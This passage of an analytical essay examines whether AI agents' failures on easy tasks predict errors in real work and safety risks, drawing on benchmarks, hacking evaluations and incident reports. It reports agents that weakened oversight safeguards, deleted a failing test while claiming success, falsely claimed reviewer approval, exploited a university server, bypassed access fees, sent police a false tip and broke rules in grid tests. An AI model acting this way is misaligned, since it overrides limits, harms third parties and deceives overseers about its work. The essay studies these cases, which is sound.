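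Companies' incident reports are another source of evidence. EconoTimes mentions one from 20 October, in which OpenAI described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Companies write such reports about serious or surprising events, so they are little help in estimating how often agents make routine errors such as copying a number wrongly.

### Sorting the causes

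The examples above fit the five causes roughly as follows, with one more example, a made-up value, from the studies discussed below.

| Cause | Example | Does it resemble a human-easy failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary slip | a sign error in a proof | yes, though it may be hard to find |
| Misunderstood goal | a generated picture instead of one made from the 3D model | sometimes, when the agent does a more familiar job |
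| Missing context | a made-up value for a detail the user left out | rarely, because people would lack the detail too |
| Poor judgement of quality | crude drawings in professional work | only if anyone could see the fault |
| Unfinished work | an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one | the check is easy, but the work isn't |

Many failures could go in more than one row. The agent that made the eight-second video may have misread "minutes" as "seconds", which would be a slip. Its video tool may have produced only short clips, or the agent may have treated a sample as enough. The finished file would look the same in each case, so only a record of the agent's steps could show which explanation is right.

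Even with such records, people disagree about why agents fail. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), people who assigned causes to agents' failures agreed with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. An AI judge matched the human labels more closely, at 0.84, but this doesn't make the human labels any more certain.

The freelance breakdown probably also understates how often missing context causes failures. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the job, and they excluded projects that required talking to the client. In ordinary jobs, people often leave something out of a request, and a good worker asks about it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agents' failures, including one in which models tended to invent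 a plausible value for a necessary missing detail instead of asking for it. An agent might book a flight for an invented date, for example, and a test with complete instructions could not reveal that kind of failure.

The review also gives reasons to doubt that success on easy steps adds up to success on whole tasks. GPT-4 produced a travel plan that met every requirement only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual requirements far more often. Stronger models working with outside checking programs later reached about 65%. A model can correctly identify one hotel as too expensive and one train as too late, yet fail to find a trip that avoids both problems. Separate questions about price and time wouldn't detect this failure to combine requirements. However, most of the models in the review are old.

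On this evidence, elementary slips spoil some real work, but they probably cause a minority of the reported failures. Faults that an ordinary person could notice seem more common, at least in the freelance work of 2025. Both conclusions depend heavily on which jobs researchers chose to study.

### How far tests of work differ from deployment

Two tests of work can give very different impressions of the same generation of models. Mazeika and colleagues cite GDPval as evidence that models were near human parity on tasks such as writing and administration, but in the same year the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in their own test. Both results can be right, because GDPval consists of particular tasks that occur in many professions, while the freelance projects are whole jobs, many of which involve video, sound or 3D design.

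Tests of realistic work can also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Fable 5 by two points on Agents' Last Exam but completed fewer than half as many of the freelance projects. The two-point lead may be due to chance. But if the two rankings do differ, a test of tasks that are easy for people can't predict both.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

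#### Rankings that change on hidden tasks

A ranking may not even hold on new tasks of the same kind. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents to help operate and maintain industrial equipment. Organisers compared the rankings on a public test with those on a hidden one. Among 20 teams in the planning contest, the rank correlation was 0.69, and hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. Among 13 teams in the contest for carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13.

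The negative figure comes from 13 teams, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship is possible. Even 0.45 would still be too weak for anyone to choose an agent by it with confidence. The planning result is firmer, but the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, and so many ties make any ranking unreliable.

Patel and colleagues propose judging a benchmark's rankings by their predictive validity, meaning how well the order of agents on known tasks matches their order on new ones. For example, a researcher could rank agents on problems with chillers and check whether the order holds for problems with hydraulic pumps. They haven't yet run the full study. Even if a ranking held on hidden test tasks, that wouldn't guarantee the same order in a factory.

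#### Which jobs the tests cover

Benchmarks for agents also concentrate on a narrow part of the economy. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations. Most of the tasks involve computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for only 1.4% of the tasks and law for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. GDPval has the widest coverage of any single benchmark, with only 220 tasks spread across nearly half of the fields. Two people who checked a sample of the matches agreed with the language model about 90% of the time.

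Wang and colleagues think researchers favour programming partly because its results are easy to verify. This preference could lead researchers to underestimate how much slips matter in law or management. A typing error often makes a program crash, but a wrong date in a contract can go unnoticed.

#### Scores that come from shortcuts

An agent can also score well without doing the work a benchmark is supposed to measure. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 records of agents' runs on 15 benchmarks. In one task, the agent had to find an efficient sequence of comparisons for sorting a list. It submitted the best known solution, which was already public, and got full marks with no sign that it had searched for one itself.

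Where they could, Shao and colleagues compared an agent's score using a shortcut with its score on the same task without it. The differences ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, apparently on a scale where 1 is full marks. A low correlation between an easy test and a work test could therefore come from inaccurate scores on the work test. The comparisons cover only cases where a shortcut existed, so they don't show that benchmark scores are generally inflated by half or more.

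### Records that would settle the matter

There is very little public data on deployed work. OpenAI's success rates come from one company whose staff know AI unusually well, and the other evidence is a few cases, interviews and incidents. None of this evidence links a model's failures on tasks that are easy for people to its errors in deployed work.

A company could learn a lot from its own logs by taking a random sample of, say, 2,000 tasks that staff had given to agents, including abandoned tasks and those with uncertain outcomes. Experts would have to check results that seemed fine as well as obvious failures, because otherwise plausible errors would count as successes. Two reviewers, working separately and without knowing how the model had done on easy tests, would then assign a cause to each failure.

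If elementary slips caused 40 of 200 failures, their share would be 20%, with a margin of error of five or six points. That is precise enough to tell whether slips are a minor problem or the main one. Researchers already collect logs on this scale from benchmarks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gathered 2,518 runs of agents doing coding, terminal and biology tasks. The coding and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps.

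The sample would also give an error rate to compare with the one on easy tests, which would address claim (c). To test claim (a), the company would have to assign similar tasks at random to several models. If staff chose the model themselves, they would probably give the hardest jobs to the one they trusted most, and the best model could end up with the worst record.

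## What do easy-task failures say about safety?

When a model fails at an easy task such as counting mugs, some people conclude that it is too weak to be dangerous, and others that it is too erratic for jobs in which a single error can have serious consequences. The first conclusion depends on the model's best performance, because an attacker needs it to succeed only once. The second depends on its worst performance, because a hospital needs it never to make certain mistakes.

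### Too weak to be dangerous?

Claude Mythos Preview is hard to reconcile with the view that such models are harmless. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and, because of its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Some people suspected hype, so Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguishes finding a weakness in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness.

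On about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding weaknesses is less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious weaknesses than in an average period of 2025, but this may be because they spent far more on the search. In curl, which has been heavily checked, the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

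The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it took over a simulated company network, an attack that has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours.

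Mythos Preview's scores on tests that are easy for people are hard to find, but its contemporary GPT-5.5 has scores on both those tests and hacking tests. In hacking, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend and close to an early version of Mythos Preview. Yet it failed nearly nine in ten of the visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers*. A model can therefore fail most of a test that people find trivial and still be a capable hacker. Poor vision is little obstacle to hacking, which mostly involves text.

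Claim (a) may still hold for hacking when models differ widely in ability. Two years before AISI's tests, the best models could barely complete beginner-level exercises, and they also did worse on easy questions than later models. But no score on an easy test is low enough to show that a model is harmless.

The AI sceptic Gary Marcus complains in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that ChatGPT can't reliably run a timer, but he also argues that AI can cause harm without being generally intelligent. A model doesn't have to be a good employee to cause harm, either. In a survey described in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, only one of 18 people thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

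### Why one success can be enough

Suppose Mythos Preview's true success rate on the simulated network is 30%, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. An attacker who can try ten times has a chance of at least one success of

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

If a model succeeds on 30% of independent attempts, the chance that all ten attempts succeed is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%. The model looks useless by a measure like pass^10, which requires every attempt to succeed, but an attacker cares about pass@10, which requires only one success in ten. Even a 1% success rate would give a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts.

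An attacker can keep asking a model for exploits until one works, because exploits are easy to check. The attacker runs each one and sees whether it opens the system, so a failed attempt uses little more than computing time. A model's worst answers therefore don't limit what an attacker can get from it. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review score single attempts, so they probably understate what a patient attacker could do.

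Failed attempts cost more when somebody is watching. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then shut the attacker out, only

0.95³² = 19%

of attempts would get through without an alert, even if the model made every step work. Erratic behaviour could therefore make a model less dangerous to a well-defended target. It offers less protection to small organisations with weak defences, since an attacker who fails against one can move on to another.

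### How many flawless trials are enough?

A low average error rate may not be good enough where a single error could do serious harm, such as when a model checks drug doses in a hospital, adjusts a water company's pumps, or works unattended overnight with permission to delete files. People tend not to check steps that look easy, and on Humanity's First Exam, a right answer to one version of a question gave little assurance that the model would get the next version right. A few successful demonstrations therefore can't show that a model is safe for such work.

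Suppose the hospital will accept a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the hospital needs enough flawless trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The number needed is about three divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials. If one failure occurs, the hospital needs about 4,700 trials in total. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the hospital's limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

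The trials also have to be independent and resemble the job. Each model gave 3,264 answers on Humanity's First Exam, but these cover only 544 prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's repeated attempts at a prompt nearly always had the same result, so they add little information about new prompts. If the job is dosing newborns, 3,000 correct doses for adults would be weak evidence of reliability.

Records of actual use can supply far more cases than a test. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. But an agent may produce hundreds of responses during one task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the cases were independent, about 2% of tasks with 200 responses would include at least one. The monitoring may also have missed some cases.

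### What checking can and can't catch

The usual reply is that nobody should rely on a model alone. Hospitals already have pharmacists check doctors' prescriptions, and a program can reject any dose above a set limit. If a model makes an error in 1 in 1,000 cases and an independent check catches 95% of those errors, an error gets through in only 1 in 20,000 cases. On this view, a model that occasionally makes absurd mistakes may be safe enough, because they are easy to catch.

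Plausible errors are a more serious problem than absurd ones. Suppose that 90% of a model's errors are absurd and a reviewer catches 99% of those, but only 20% of the plausible ones. Out of 1,000 errors, the reviewer would miss 9 absurd ones and 80 plausible ones. Review would catch about 91% of the errors, but about 90% of those left would be plausible. Humanity's First Exam mostly measures absurd errors, nearly all of which the reviewer would catch.

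Coding agents in real use sometimes make errors that are easy to miss. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2%. One agent, updating a set of automatic tests, deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests. A manager who read only the summary would have found nothing wrong. Agents also evaded checks on their work in about 2% of sessions, possibly including some of the same ones, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved it.

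These failures are harder to contain than a miscount because they make the check less reliable. A second program that compared the tests before and after would have caught the deletion. Checking can therefore still work if it doesn't rely on what the agent reports.

### Agents that don't stop

An agent can also do harm without making any mistake in its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude models running commands on other organisations' servers, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a fee or access code, and getting around limits on a web-fetching tool. Most cases seem to have happened in tests, but the websites were real, and some belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

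Most of the actions were what Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server. In another, which came from actual work at Anthropic, Mythos 5 was helping a researcher there with a statistics project and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

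The best-known case looks more like a failure of common sense. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

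The police site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators, so an ordinary safeguard limited the damage. But Anthropic didn't discover the tip for more than two months. An agent's action can therefore go unnoticed for months even when most people would see at once that it was wrong.

Some more serious incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. A faulty set-up had connected Claude to the internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three cases. It later found the fourth in records that the first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

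### Would an easy test have given warning?

Ordinary easy tests would probably not have predicted most of this behaviour. A trick question or a counting task has a right answer that the model is allowed to give, and Kelly and colleagues even counted refusals as failures. Such tests therefore can't show what an agent does when it can only finish a task by breaking a rule. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) draws a related distinction, defining a safety test as one that measures a model's tendency to cause harm rather than a specific capability.

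A model with a higher score could even behave this way more often, since a model that couldn't find the flaw in the university's server would have had to stop. But more capable models aren't always less restrained. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes one set of coding tests in which researchers wrote the start of the model's response for it. Mythos Preview then acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Opus 4.6.

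The false murder tip is the incident that an easy test would most plausibly have predicted, but Haiku would probably have given the right answer if asked whether to send police an invented tip. It failed to apply that knowledge while working on another task, as may also have happened with the models that wrote the usual coaching plan in KWBench. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, clearer instructions might have prevented some of the incidents, but people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

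#### Simple rules in a small grid

A 2025 pilot study, *I Tested LLM Agents on Simple Safety Rules*, comes closer to testing whether an agent will stop. Agents had to reach a green square on a six-by-six grid while obeying a rule such as never stepping on red. They could do both in half of the scenarios. In the rest, they could reach the green square only by breaking the rule, so the right choice was to give up, which the instructions allowed.

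Each of six small models had to follow three rules, with four scenarios per rule and ten trials per scenario, for 120 trials per model. OpenAI's o4 mini followed the rule in every trial and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking in 96.7% of them, but Llama 4 Scout did so in 75% and Llama 4 Maverick in 68.3%. With so few trials, even o4 mini's perfect record is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.5%, and the gap between the two Llama models could easily be due to chance.

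The rules also made agents worse at tasks they could have completed safely. When agents could take a simple detour around red squares, their average success rate fell from 80% without the rule to 14% with it. A company that saw such a drop would be tempted to relax the rule.

Agents often followed the rule against picking up a blue key only because they were bad at picking up anything. The study suggests that Maverick broke rules more often than Scout partly because it was better at handling objects. A fair test of obedience therefore has to measure ability separately. Suppose one agent picks up the key in 90 of 100 trials without the rule and in 2 of 100 with it, while another picks it up in 3 of 100 without the rule and in none with it. The second agent breaks the rule less often, but only the first has shown that it obeys, because the second rarely picks up the key even when it is allowed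 to.

Reviewers objected that the grid was too simple to represent real work and the models were too small. However, a programmer who commented on the study reported that, in practice, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 repeatedly saved unfinished code to a project despite strongly worded instructions to wait until every test passed. This is one person's experience with old models, but it involves the same conflict between finishing a task and obeying a limit.

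Even a realistic safety test may give the wrong failure rate. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's tests and in comparable real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

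The setting matters too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had internet access and none of its usual hacking safeguards. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.01% from monitoring, which counts responses by a different model. Neither figure would be a reliable estimate of how often an agent would take such actions in an ordinary office.

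Nobody seems to have checked whether agents that break simple rules in a grid also work around restrictions on real websites. AI companies could check by giving several models the grid test, measuring their ability, and comparing the results with how often each model worked around restrictions in similar real tasks. Adding a trick-question test would show whether trick questions predict anything about restraint that the grid test doesn't.
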